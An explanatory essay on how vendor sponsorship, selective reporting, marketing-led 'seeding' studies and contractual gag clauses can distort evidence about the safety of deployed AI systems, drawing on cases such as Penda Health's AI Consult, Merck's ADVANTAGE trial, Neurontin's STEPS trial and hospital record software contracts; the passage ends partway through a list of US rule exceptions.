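# How commercial arrangements can corrupt evidence about the safety of deployed AI systems

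## What deployment evidence is and where a sponsor can alter it

Deployment evidence is data or reports on how an AI system behaves in real use, as opposed to laboratory tests. Examples include a hospital's log of the warnings its software gave and the crash reports a robotaxi company files with a regulator. For the most advanced general-purpose models, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts this evidence into data on how customers integrate and use a model, usage data from individual applications, and data on incidents and wider effects.

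The people who supply this evidence often have a commercial tie to the vendor, the company that makes or sells the system. Many work for a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital or police force. A sponsor is whoever pays for a study, test or endorsement, whether in money, credits, discounts or access.

Laboratory tests cannot replace evidence from use. A model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, does not reliably predict what the model does in practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and testers cannot foresee every failure because they cannot foresee every use. Conditions also change after release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that data change over time and that users adapt their behaviour to the system's output. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool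 called AI Consult, which sends a clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and flags possible mistakes in green, yellow or red. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's staff tested the tool extensively before launch, but noticed only when they sat with clinicians at work that many simultaneous requests had slowed it until its advice came too late to be useful.

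Buyers rely on deployment evidence to choose between products, and regulators rely on it to catch what testing missed. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) lists the relevant duties in the EU's AI Act, which cover monitoring and serious-incident reporting for high-risk systems (Articles 72 and 73) and the conduct of deployers (Article 26). The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Deployment evidence is also needed for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Such an argument eventually needs a figure for how often the system fails in the field.

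### Four arrangements, and why they exist

Commercial ties affect the evidence mainly through four arrangements. The simplest is the vendor contract, which may include a gag clause, a term that forbids or discourages the user from disclosing faults or test results. A police force that licenses face-matching software under such a clause may be unable to show its own accuracy tests to a neighboring force.

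A partner case study is a published account of a deployer's results, written with the vendor or approved by it. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) is one, because staff of both organisations wrote it. Under an early-access agreement, selected people get a system before general release, with conditions on what they may say about it. For example, a programmer might receive a new coding model three weeks early and promise not to publish any comparison with rival models. A cardiologist who takes a fee to recommend a symptom checker is giving a sponsored endorsement.

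In practice, the boundaries are unclear. When OpenAI (2026) launched its products for healthcare, it named eight hospitals and health systems as early users and published a favourable statement from an executive at one of them, Boston Children's Hospital. OpenAI mentioned no payment, but an early customer still has a tie to the vendor. An outside evaluator may have one too, because the term covers any organisation other than the vendor that tests the system and does not imply independence.

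There are good reasons for such ties. Vendors control access and hold the data and much of the money. In driving, a crash count means little without the number of miles driven, and the operator holds that figure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Waymo, whose mileage records allowed a comparison between its crashes over 7.14 million miles without a human driver and a benchmark for human drivers. Public crash databases could not have supported that comparison. In health, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), developers track the stability of the product while the organisations that adopt it oversee safety in the clinic, so a full picture needs data from both.

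There also isn't much evidence free of commercial ties to use instead. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. OpenAI paid for the Penda study, which covered 39,849 patient visits and is the source for the slowdown described above. A reader who rejected all evidence with a commercial tie would lose findings like that one.

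### Five points of influence

A sponsor can alter evidence by influencing whom a study observes, what it counts, who writes the report, what the parties may publish, and how people later cite the result. To see how these effects add up, suppose twelve hospitals use an AI assistant to draft the list of medicines that each patient takes home. In three months it drafts 60,000 lists, of which 300 contain a serious error, such as a tenfold dose, so the true rate of serious errors is 5 per 1,000 lists.

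The vendor pays for a study and proposes running it at four of the twelve hospitals. Its reasons are sensible, since these four have used the assistant longest and their pharmacies can spare staff for research. But well-staffed pharmacies also keep tidier drug records, and the assistant makes fewer mistakes when the records it reads are tidy. The study finds 40 bad lists in 20,000, or 2 per 1,000, while the rate at the eight unstudied hospitals is 6.5 per 1,000.

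California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, the moments when the automated system stops driving. Lin and colleagues note that companies choose their own routes, vehicles and test strategies, so a low disengagement rate may reflect easy routes. At Penda, the choice of site and the choice of weeks both mattered. Korom and colleagues describe the network as a particularly strong setting for digital tools. Their headline results come from the seven weeks in which managers coached clinicians to heed the alerts. In those weeks, clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. In the month before the coaching, the difference was 4%, which could have been due to chance.

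The analysts next count the errors. The study of the hospital assistant includes an error only if it reached a patient, and pharmacists caught 30 of the 40, so 10 remain. The analysts then need a denominator, the total number of uses, cases or alerts against which they count errors or harms. They use the number of times staff opened the assistant, because the software logs it automatically. Staff opened it 40,000 times to produce 20,000 lists, so the rate is now 0.25 per 1,000, a twentieth of the true figure.

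Real counts of unsafe advice from the same system can also differ widely, even if neither is false. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had a panel of physicians review 1,469 uses of the same version. The panel judged 115 responses (7.8%) potentially harmful and 37 of those (2.5% of the total) a major concern, although follow-up found no patient who had come to harm. If the true rate were 7.8%, a random sample of 99 would contain no unsafe responses about once in 3,000 tries. At 2.5%, this would happen about once in twelve. The two groups probably used different thresholds for "unsafe", though the reviewers and the months also differed.

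How harm is categorized can affect a safety finding as much as where thresholds are set. In the later study, Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. Yet the safety reports they examined include the death of an infant for whom the tool had raised several red alerts, at a time when clinicians could not reliably see them. The researchers describe the case openly, but someone who reads only the finding about active harm will not learn of it.

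The vendor's medical writer then drafts the report on the hospital assistant, and the hospital pharmacists check the facts and find nothing to correct. The summary gives the rate of 0.25 per 1,000 and the hours that staff saved, while the 30 errors that pharmacists caught are on page 14. In the Penda study, OpenAI took part in the analysis and reporting, and employed seven of the eighteen authors. The abstract reports a fall in diagnostic and treatment errors, which physicians judged from clinicians' notes. It omits a result stated plainly in the body of the paper: 3.8% of patients in the AI group still felt unwell at follow-up, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The abstract also reports that all clinicians in a survey agreed that the tool improved care, but not that 36 of the 57 with access to it had answered.

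A sponsor can also delay or block evidence at publication. One of the eight hospitals outside the invented study finds a run of wrong doses on its children's ward, and a pharmacist writes it up. The hospital's contract gives the vendor prepublication review, the right to see, change, delay or block a report before it appears. The vendor asks for a delay until it has fixed the fault. When the fix arrives, the pharmacist has moved to another job and nobody submits the report. The pharmacist had not registered the work. Registration means publicly recording a study's plan before its results are known, and it would have let outsiders see that something was missing.

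The last alterations happen after publication. The vendor's brochure describes the assistant as "proven safe in live use at four leading hospitals", and a thirteenth hospital copies the phrase into its safety case. Neither document gives the total number of hospitals the four came from. Something similar but milder happened to the Penda study. In its July 2025 announcement, OpenAI disclosed its financial support and the lack of a significant difference for patients. On its product page of January 2026, OpenAI cited the study as evidence from live deployments and mentioned neither, though it did call the evidence early. Findings can also be misreported without a sponsor's involvement. The Kenyan journalist Muriuki (2025) wrote in *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* that the study had appeared in *Nature Medicine*, but it was a preprint, a paper released before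 peer review.

### False data and selected data

Every statement about the hospital assistant is true except the brochure's word "proven". This differs from false data, where someone invents, changes or mislabels a record. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented incidents of false data in medicine, in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators. An auditor can expose that by comparing the report with the original records, but the same check would find nothing wrong with the hospital assistant's evidence, because every record matches. To detect selection, an auditor has to know what was left out, which here includes the other eight hospitals, the 30 errors that pharmacists caught and the report from the children's ward.

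Selection can mislead even when results differ only by luck. Suppose all twelve hospitals had the same true rate of 5 errors per 1,000 lists, and each honestly audited 300 lists. Each would expect one or two errors but would have about a 22% chance of finding none, so two or three hospitals would probably report a clean audit. A vendor could pass on only those reports and mislead without saying anything false. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) explores this with a mathematical model in which a propagandist shares genuine results selectively with policy makers. Although each shared result is real, the selection misrepresents the statistical make-up of all the available evidence. The model shows that the method can work, but the paper includes the caveat that modelling alone cannot establish that the tobacco industry's campaigns succeeded in this way.

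The selection can also happen before any results exist. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund researchers whose views and methods already suit the company, then don't interfere with their work. A vendor might give free credits to a team that measures time saved and none to a team that measures wrong doses, so that only the first team can afford to publish. Sponsorship bias, the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor's product more often than other studies do, can arise this way even when every researcher is honest. A seeding trial, which a company presents as research but runs mainly to get participants to use its product, may likewise contain only accurate records.

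### Why safety evidence is more exposed

A vendor that claims its assistant saves time has to produce a study to show it, but the vendor benefits when nothing is published about harm, because a buyer who finds no reports of harm is inclined to conclude that there was none.

A study can also easily find no serious harm, because serious harms are rare. When a study of *n* uses finds no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. Penda's 99 cases without harm therefore ruled out only rates above roughly 3%. Much larger studies have the same limitation. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of AI Consult's second version with 9,691 patients. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool. The paper still warns that the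 trial could not detect rare severe harms and that similar results in the two groups do not prove equal safety. Even for treatment failure, which affected about 2% of patients, a trial would need some 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference, according to the co-author Bilal Mateen in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. The Gates Foundation funded the AI Consult trial, so vendor funding did not cause this limitation. But a vendor that pays for small studies can expect most of them to find no serious harm, whether or not the system is safe.

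When harm occurs, few people report it. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which the median rate of under-reporting for adverse drug reactions was 94%. Even severe reactions can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* reports that only 4% of 674 Canadian cases over six years reached the national monitoring programme. Software errors may be even harder to recognise, because if a doctor has signed a list on which software entered the wrong dose, the mistake looks like the doctor's.

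That leaves the vendor most likely to know first. Lin and colleagues point out that the developer or operator usually has the fullest record of uses, system data and failures. In the invented example, each of the twelve hospitals using the assistant might notice a single tenfold dose in three months and blame a tired doctor. If the vendor receives the logs from all twelve, it can see a pattern. Whether the hospitals hear of it depends on what the law and their contracts require.

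## Recognising studies run for marketing

A sponsor's influence can start with the decision to run a study, as it does in a seeding trial. Doctors had long suspected drug companies of running such trials to gain prescribers for their drugs, and lawsuits proved it by making two companies' internal files public.

### The ADVANTAGE trial

In early 1999 the American drug company Merck was preparing to launch Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that it hoped to sell as gentler on the stomach than older drugs. About two months before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx, 600 doctors began enrolling patients in a trial called ADVANTAGE. According to NEJM Clinician, 2,785 patients received Vioxx and 2,772 received naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial assigned the drugs at random, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which. After three months, 5.9% of the Vioxx patients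 had stopped taking their drug, compared with 8.1% of the naproxen patients. The journal *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the results in 2003.

Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008), in *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial*, concluded from Merck's own letters, reports and presentations that its marketing division had designed the trial to meet a marketing objective. The division had also collected, analysed and disseminated both the scientific and the marketing data. The surgeon David Gorski, in Respectful Insolence's *When clinical trials are designed by the marketing department* (2008), lists the tasks that a Merck slide assigned to marketing, including writing the protocol, choosing the sites, analysing the data and preparing the publications. Jeffrey Lisse, the 2003 article's first author and an academic whom Merck did not employ, told the *New York Times* that Merck "designed the trial, paid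 for the trial, ran the trial" and sent him a finished draft to edit.

Merck chose the doctors for its ADVANTAGE trial of Vioxx for what they might prescribe. Its earlier Vioxx trials had relied on specialists, but primary care doctors wrote about 60% of the prescriptions in this market. When the marketing department nominated staff for an internal award, it said ADVANTAGE aimed to have these doctors try the product "to accelerate uptake" and to gather data that mattered to them as customers. After the FDA approved Vioxx, Merck tracked how many prescriptions the participating doctors wrote for it and for a competing drug.

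Merck told patients and investigators, as well as the ethics boards that had to approve the trial, that it measured how well the stomach tolerated Vioxx. This was true, but Hill and colleagues found that Merck had hidden the trial's marketing purpose from all of them. One employee deleted a reference to seeding and explained that the trial might be a seeding study, "but let's not call it that in our internal documents".

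Spreading patients thinly also limited what any one doctor could learn about harm. David Egilman, a co-author of the 2008 paper, wrote on the blog Healthcare Renewal (2008) that eight patients on Vioxx had heart attacks during the trial, compared with one on naproxen. With nine cases across 600 sites, at least 591 sites saw none. Only someone with the pooled data, which Merck held, could see the difference between the drugs. Egilman adds that Merck left ADVANTAGE out of its application for a more favourable safety label and gave the FDA the results only after repeated requests. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 amid concern about heart attacks. It later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to people who said the drug had harmed them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Merck faces another round of criticism* (2008).

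### Merck's reply and the editors' account

The files became available because patients sued. Hill's team had been preparing an expert witness for the plaintiffs and had access to about a million documents. *Bad seed?* (2008), an article written for members of ethics boards, describes the search. The team looked for terms such as "seeding trial" and "marketing", read the roughly 2,000 documents that came up, and kept about 100. This search could easily miss a memo that defended a trial on scientific grounds. Plaintiffs' lawyers had also paid the authors for work on the lawsuits, although a charity, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, funded the paper itself. The evidence against Merck therefore comes from people who had been paid to work for the plaintiffs and who chose which documents to show.

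Merck accused them of picking documents to fit their thesis. Its scientific spokesman, Jonathan Edelman, said that ADVANTAGE compared Vioxx with a commonly used older painkiller in ordinary medical practices, on complaints such as heartburn and abdominal pain. VIGOR, a larger Merck trial, measured ulcers and bleeding instead. Edelman said that a medical department had designed and run ADVANTAGE, and that Merck's heads of clinical research and biostatistics had approved it. He also said that the remark about seeding came from a public affairs employee who did not understand the term, and that the award nomination was merely praise for marketing staff who had made good use of the research.

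Testimony supports Hill and colleagues about who was in charge. The medical department belonged to US Human Health, the Merck division that sold drugs in the United States. The division's president, David Anstice, agreed under questioning that marketing had initiated and conducted the trial, but added that this was done "by doctors in marketing". Both sides were therefore partly right, because doctors did the technical work but answered to a marketing executive.

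It is harder to settle whether the trial was scientifically redundant. By Egilman's own account, it started at the same time as VIGOR, although critics often say that VIGOR had already answered the question. His better argument is that Merck had already compared Vioxx with three other older painkillers in osteoarthritis and with naproxen in other kinds of pain. That left only a narrow gap, the comparison with naproxen in osteoarthritis. Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, called small marketing studies "intellectually redundant" in an e-mail, although Edelman says that Scolnick was worried about the heart results and did not object to the research question. Hill himself told *Bad seed?* that the science behind ADVANTAGE was sound, if weaker than VIGOR's.

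Harold Sox, who edited the *Annals* when it published the trial, learned the trial's purpose years later from a letter that Egilman sent to the journal. *Seeding Trials* (Sox and Rennie, 2008) explains that the journal had accepted the article because doctors would want to know that few patients stopped taking either drug. The Hindu's *Vioxx* (2008) quotes the editor as saying that the journal would have rejected the article if it had known the trial's apparent purpose.

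But Sox and Rennie also doubt that intent is the right test. A trial that settles an important question is useful even if the company ran it to sell a drug. They suggest that doctors look instead at whether earlier trials had already answered the question, or should have. This test is practical for anyone judging evidence because they can check the earlier research themselves, while a company can always claim a scientific motive.

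### The STEPS trial

The other documented case, a cruder one, is STEPS, a trial that Parke-Davis, now part of Pfizer, ran in the mid-1990s, in which doctors gradually raised the dose of its epilepsy drug Neurontin. MDedge's *Details of 'Unethical' Gabapentin Trial Revealed* describes a 2011 paper in which Samuel Krumholz, Egilman and Joseph Ross analysed the company's files. Parke-Davis recruited 772 doctors, many with little or no research experience, who enrolled 2,759 patients, an average of fewer than four each. All the patients took Neurontin, so the trial had no comparison group, and everyone knew which drug the patients were taking. One ethics board rejected the study twice because its measures were too vague to support any scientific conclusion. Sales representatives recorded patients' data and sat in on appointments, where they promoted Neurontin and discouraged the use of a rival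 drug.

Parke-Davis's trial of Neurontin had no control group for assessing the drug's safety, but the company used one to measure whether the trial increased sales. Without telling the participating doctors, its marketing department tracked their prescribing and compared it with that of neurologists who had not joined the trial. Prescriptions of Neurontin rose by 38% after doctors attended an introductory briefing, and only those who took part prescribed more.

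The marketing team reported its success in a June 1996 memo, before the company had released any patient results, according to Psychiatric News' *When Drug Marketing Masqueraded as Scientific Study*. Two journals later published articles from the trial, both generally favourable to Neurontin. When MDedge asked for comment, Pfizer defended the drug's record but did not address how the trial was run.

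Egilman and Ross co-wrote the papers on both ADVANTAGE and STEPS, and the STEPS paper's three authors had all worked as consultants in litigation against the manufacturer. This has little bearing on whether the quotations from company files are real, but it matters more for judging how typical the two trials were, since lawyers look for the worst cases.

### What German records show

Germany offers a broader view, because companies there must by law notify the authorities of every study of a drug already on sale. For *Contribution of industry funded post-marketing studies to drug safety* (2017), Spelsberg, Prugger and colleagues had to use freedom-of-information requests to obtain the notifications for 558 studies registered between 2008 and 2010. Transparency International Germany, an anti-corruption group to which several of the researchers belonged, sued two of the authorities for access.

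Companies planned to include more than a million patients and 126,000 doctors (some counted more than once). A typical study had 600 patients and 63 doctors, with a median of eight patients per doctor. The median fee was €200 per patient and €2,000 per doctor for each study, but one study offered more than €2 million per doctor. Altogether, sponsors planned to pay doctors over €217 million. Fees were on average twice as high when the drug was new to the market. Nearly three quarters of the notifications contained no study plan.

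The legal justification for such studies is that they can find rare side effects, but most were too small to do so. A study needs about 30,000 patients to detect a reaction that affects 1 in 10,000. Only 21 of the 558 studies had a planned enrolment of more than 10,000.

Under many of the contracts, all data and results were confidential and belonged to the sponsor. One contract, from the drug company Merck Serono (which is separate from the maker of Vioxx), required clinics and doctors to keep results secret for at least ten years after the agreement ended. Spelsberg and colleagues also found contracts that required doctors to report side effects only to the sponsor, which stopped them from reporting directly to the public scheme that collects such reports.

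Nobody outside the companies knows what happened to the reports that sponsors received. The researchers could not identify any reports from the 558 studies in the regulator's public database, because it does not record which study a report came from. Sponsors may have passed on many reports or very few. The researchers had the same problem when they asked about a safety study of dabigatran, a blood thinner. A doctors' association held reports of 68 severe reactions to the drug, but no one could link them to any study. The researchers found published articles from only five of the 558 studies.

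These are planned figures, so the actual patient numbers and payments may have differed. They also predate a 2012 reform of European drug-safety law, which now forbids safety studies that promote a product.

In *Impact of physicians' participation in non-interventional post-marketing studies on their prescription habits*, Koch, Schleeff and colleagues compared German doctors who took part in such studies with similar doctors who did not. Those who took part prescribed more of the drug under study, but none of the marketing features that the researchers examined predicted a larger difference. Some doctors may have joined because they already liked the drug, and privacy law limited what the researchers could find out about them. If taking part did cause the difference, a study without obvious marketing features may increase prescribing as much as a study with them.

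### How common marketing-led trials are

The best-known estimate comes from Barbour, Burch and colleagues (2016), in *Characterisation of trials where marketing purposes have been influential in study design*. Six researchers and journal editors read 194 drug trials that six leading medical journals had published in 2011. They suspected a marketing purpose in 41 (21%) and thought it possible in another 14 (7%). Manufacturers had funded all 55 of these trials and 106 of the 194, so the 41 suspected trials made up about two in five of those funded by manufacturers.

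The suspected trials recruited at a median of 171 centres and enrolled about nine patients at each. Trials that the raters cleared had a median of 13 centres and 37 patients at each. This difference is weaker evidence than it appears, because the raters had agreed beforehand to treat many small sites as a sign of marketing, a circularity that Barbour and colleagues acknowledge. The raters had no internal documents to check their verdicts against, and the editors of the four journals that had published the suspected trials disagreed with those verdicts. Ross, who co-wrote the papers on ADVANTAGE and STEPS, was one of the raters.

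The team also tested whether a computer could identify the suspected trials from their published features alone. It sorted the trials into two groups by similarity, without using the raters' verdicts. One group contained 36 of the 41 suspected trials, but also 33 that the raters had cleared and 10 that they were unsure about, so the raters had suspected fewer than half of the trials in that group.

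Poor methods did not distinguish the suspected trials either. They were more likely than the cleared trials to keep clinicians unaware of which treatment a patient received, and 83% of them mentioned safety in the abstract, compared with 54% of the cleared trials. The 21% figure is best read as the share of trials that six informed readers found suspicious.

A trial run for marketing can still have value. Barbour and colleagues give the example of ISIS-2, a trial of the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in heart attacks. The researchers already believed that the drug worked and ran the trial to persuade other doctors. *Marketing trials, marketing tricks* describes commercial influence as a spectrum and distinguishes a trial's marketing functions from the design features that serve marketing. ADVANTAGE served a marketing function but had a largely respectable design, while STEPS had a weak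 design.

### Seven signs

The table collects the signs that recur in these cases and shows who is in a position to notice them.

| Sign | Example from medicine | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Many sites with few users each | About nine patients per site in ADVANTAGE, fewer than four per doctor in STEPS | Any reader, if the report gives both numbers |
| Participants chosen as future buyers | Primary care doctors in ADVANTAGE | A reader can suspect it; internal documents give the reason |
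| Payment above the work done | Possible in the German studies, where fees reached €2 million per doctor | Participants, from their contracts |
| No comparison group | STEPS | Any reader |
| A question already answered | ADVANTAGE, in part | Anyone who searches earlier research |
| Marketing staff in charge | ADVANTAGE and STEPS | Participants, if sales staff appear; otherwise only internal documents show it |
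| Tracking of later purchases | ADVANTAGE and STEPS | Usually only people with internal documents |

Publicly visible signs are weak evidence of motive. Companies may need many sites to recruit quickly or to include different kinds of patients, and Sox and Rennie warn that none of the clues they list is very specific. They advise ethics boards to start asking questions when a study shows several of them. Marketing studies can also lack some of these signs. ADVANTAGE, for example, had a comparison group and an academic as first author.

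The strongest signs are the purchase tracking and the role of marketing staff, but both are mostly hidden. Health Imaging's *Vioxx ADVANTAGE trial revealed as a marketing scheme; docs prepped for media* reports that Hill and colleagues thought intent "nearly impossible to prove" without internal documents. Job titles can also mislead. Merck, for example, could truthfully say that a medical department had run its trial.

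Unlike later readers, people whom a company invites to take part in a study can ask questions before they agree. Sox and Rennie suggest that ethics boards ask whether a study is a seeding trial, since a sponsor would hesitate to lie when its e-mails might surface in court. A hospital invited to join an AI pilot could ask which department is paying for it and whether the sales team will see the list of participants, and it should ask for the answers in writing.

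### An AI pilot with free credits

Suppose the vendor of the invented medicine-list assistant wants to sell it to family doctors and announces a "real-world safety study" in 200 practices, with three doctors at each. Over eight weeks, each doctor uses the assistant for 40 lists and spends five minutes a week on a form that asks about problems. Each practice receives $6,000 in credits, of which the study uses $1,000. The sales team picks practices whose current software contracts end within a year.

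Most of the signs are present. Each site has few users, the vendor chose the sites as likely buyers, and no practice works without the assistant for comparison. Each practice keeps $5,000 in credits for filling in forms that take two hours in total. It can spend the credits only on the assistant, which gives its doctors a reason to keep using it after the study ends that a cash fee would not. One sign is missing, because the vendor has tested the assistant only in hospitals and does not yet know how it performs in family practice.

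Suppose the assistant makes 5 serious errors per 1,000 lists, as it did in the hospitals. The 600 doctors produce 24,000 lists, which should contain about 120 serious errors. But a doctor who uses it for only 40 lists has an 82% chance of seeing none. About 490 doctors would finish the study with no bad experience to report, and many might recommend the assistant to colleagues in good faith. Their praise would be almost no evidence of its safety. Doctors who did receive a bad list might not report it either, since the form relies on them noticing the error.

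The same pilot could still produce good evidence if, for example, a pharmacist from outside the company checked a random sample of 2,000 lists against patients' records. The study would then yield a usable error rate, and the vendor would still win customers. As with ADVANTAGE, someone judging the result should focus less on the vendor's motive and more on who looked for errors and how.

An outsider who reads only the published report would probably learn how many practices took part and that the study had no comparison group. The report might mention the credits but not the expiring contracts. These details would justify setting aside the satisfaction scores and asking for the error count, but not calling the study a seeding trial.

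### Where the analogy with drugs fails

Sox and Rennie argue that seeding trials in medicine could happen only because companies hid the purpose from everyone who might have refused. But software pilots are often openly commercial. A police force that tries a transcription tool free for two months knows that the vendor hopes for a contract, and it is sensible to try a product before buying it. The problem arises if someone later presents the pilot as a safety study. A buyer can check for this by comparing the original agreement with the later publication. The purpose has changed if the agreement was about onboarding and conversion to a paid plan but the publication describes the pilot as an evaluation.

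Tracking sales is also weaker evidence of a marketing motive when the product is software. A company that sells subscriptions has to log use and renewals to send bills, and the same logs supply the denominator for an error rate. STEPS was damning because it measured sales carefully and patients carelessly. An AI pilot would have the same imbalance if its plan counted active users every week but assigned nobody to check the output for errors.

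Repeating a study is also easier to justify for an AI system than for a drug. A drug keeps the same chemical structure, while a vendor may replace the model behind an AI system several times a year, which can reopen questions that an earlier study had settled. A wide spread of sites can also be a strength. In the earlier invented example, the study of four well-staffed hospitals missed most of the problem. A study with a few users at each of the twelve hospitals would have given a fairer picture, provided someone checked the lists.

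AI pilots may be less protected by ethics review than drug trials are. Parke-Davis had to submit STEPS to ethics boards, one of which rejected it twice. If a family practice treats an AI pilot as an ordinary software purchase, an ethics board may never see the plan, and the patients whose medicine lists the assistant drafts may not know that a study is under way.

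## Finding contract clauses that stop customers reporting problems

Even a well-run pilot is of little use to other buyers if participants are not allowed to describe what went wrong. Some of the German drug-study contracts required doctors to report side effects only to the sponsor. A software contract can restrict a hospital or police force in much the same way.

Such a clause makes silence less informative. Suppose a buyer thinks the invented medicine-list assistant is equally likely to be sound or to have a serious fault. If it has a fault and its users are free to talk, the buyer has a 60% chance of hearing about it. Hearing nothing then lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to 29%. If a gag clause cuts the chance of hearing about a fault to 10%, hearing nothing lowers the probability only to 47%.

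### Five clauses to look for

A clause can stop people from reporting faults even if it never mentions faults. The wording in this table is invented, but it shows the kind of language to look for.

| Clause | Wording | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | "Confidential Information includes the Software's performance and screen displays" | A customer cannot show a fault to other customers |
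| Non-disparagement | "Customer shall not make statements that harm Vendor's reputation" | Customers may publish praise but not criticism |
| Ban on publishing tests | "Customer shall not disclose benchmark results without consent" | The vendor chooses which results appear |
| Ownership of logs | "All usage data belong to Vendor" | A customer may know of errors but lack the denominator |
| Liability | "Customer is solely responsible for verifying all output" | A software fault may go on record as a user's mistake |

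The confidentiality clause usually matters most. Its scope depends on how the contract defines confidential information, and that definition may be many pages away. If it includes screen displays, a doctor cannot publish a screenshot that would prove a fault. With an AI system, a screenshot is often the simplest proof because it can show both what the user entered and what the system answered.

Bans on publishing test results are known as DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist who published speed tests of several databases in the early 1980s. Oracle's database did badly. DeWitt told eWeek that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called the head of his university department and demanded that the university fire him. The university kept DeWitt on, but database companies other than IBM soon began to forbid customers to publish such figures.

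When the data company Databricks removed its own version of the clause, it described the clause as the industry standard (Databricks, 2021). In *Transparency in benchmarking*, an article for the database company PlanetScale, Dicken writes that many cloud vendors restrict comparative tests. Amazon's cloud business used a reciprocal term instead. Under the version in force in 2020, quoted by the database blog Small Datum (2020), customers agreed that Amazon could test their products and publish the results, regardless of those products' own terms. That might make a rival software company hesitate, but it wouldn't deter a hospital, which has no software product for Amazon to test.

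DeWitt's tests measured speed, but a ban on disclosing "performance" can also cover error rates. Suppose a hospital tries two AI assistants on the same 500 patient records and finds two serious errors from one and nine from the other. It can buy the better product, but if both licences contain the ban, it needs both vendors' consent to publish the comparison, and the vendor that did worse has a strong reason to refuse.

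### Hospital record software

The best-documented case of such clauses involves electronic health records, the software hospitals use to keep patients' notes and order their drugs. In March 2009 the sociologist Ross Koppel and the software designer David Kreda described the industry's contracts in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. According to Penn Medicine, Koppel's employer, they argued that "hold harmless" terms left vendors almost free of liability, even when a hospital followed their instructions exactly.

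Vendors relied on the legal doctrine of the "learned intermediary", which presumes that doctors, nurses and pharmacists can recognise and correct the software's mistakes. Koppel and Kreda gave examples of mistakes that a busy clinician could easily miss. Some software confused pounds with kilograms when it calculated doses by weight. Reading pounds as kilograms produces 2.2 times the right dose. Other software wrongly removed warnings about fatal drug allergies. In one case a trauma team noticed that a program had miscalculated the pressure inside patients' skulls.

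According to Koppel and Kreda, most contracts also prohibited hospitals from openly disclosing faults, even to other hospitals with the same software. The two kinds of term are worse together than alone, because the liability term makes a hospital responsible for catching an error while the confidentiality term prevents it from learning about the error from a hospital that has already caught it. A hospital that discloses a fault publicly also reveals a mistake it may have to pay for.

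Koppel and Kreda accepted that vendors should not be held responsible for misuse or for medical circumstances nobody could have foreseen. They wanted professional bodies to oppose blanket hold-harmless terms, and they wanted the law to make it easier to disclose faults that affect safety. The American Medical Informatics Association, a society for specialists in health data, went further and called hold-harmless clauses unethical in a position paper reported in CAP Today's *Newsbytes* (2011).

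Few outsiders had seen the contracts until 2015, when Politico used public records requests to obtain eleven of them from hospitals and health systems in New York, California and Florida. The contracts covered six of the largest vendors, according to Healthcare Dive. Becker's Hospital Review's *Investigation reveals 'gag clauses' built into Epic, Cerner, Allscripts EHR contracts* reports that ten of the eleven contained clauses that vendors could use to keep large amounts of information from the public.

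The vendors replied that the restrictions applied only to breaches of intellectual property and that they rarely invoked them. Even if both statements are true, the clauses could still have prevented reports, because a doctor who reads one may stay silent without the vendor ever invoking it. A count of enforcement actions is therefore a poor measure of how many reports the clauses prevented. Politico's figure comes from a small sample of eleven contracts, and records requests reach only organisations that must answer them. The finding shows that vendors had the power to block reports, but not how often they used it. WBUR (2019) noted that nobody had made an official count of gag clauses.

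Khairat, Coleman and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination*, asked health-data specialists what they were allowed to publish. Of 126 respondents, 21% could publish screenshots of their record system freely, 7% could with permission, and 63% could not at all. The medical informatics chief at one large academic hospital said that the vendor's document listing its limits on screenshots was itself confidential.

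The survey probably overstates the problem. The researchers approached about 3,000 people, and those who had faced a restriction had more reason to answer. Hospitals can be an obstacle as well as vendors, since they have reputations to protect and some silence their own staff. About half of the respondents whose hospitals used open-source software or had built their own also faced restrictions.

### The American rule on communications

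Congress addressed such clauses in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the rule implementing that part of the act appeared in May 2020. eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications* bars a developer from restricting what anyone communicates about six subjects: the software's usability, its security, its ability to exchange data with other systems, users' experiences with it, how people have used it, and the developer's business practices in exchanging health data.

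Protection is strongest for reports to official bodies. Anyone may tell a government agency, a hospital accreditor or a patient safety organisation about harm or a hazard, even if the report contains trade secrets. A warning to another hospital or an article in a journal has weaker protection, because the developer can rely on several exceptions:

- It may restrict its own employees and contractors.
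- It may keep secret the parts of the software that users do not see.
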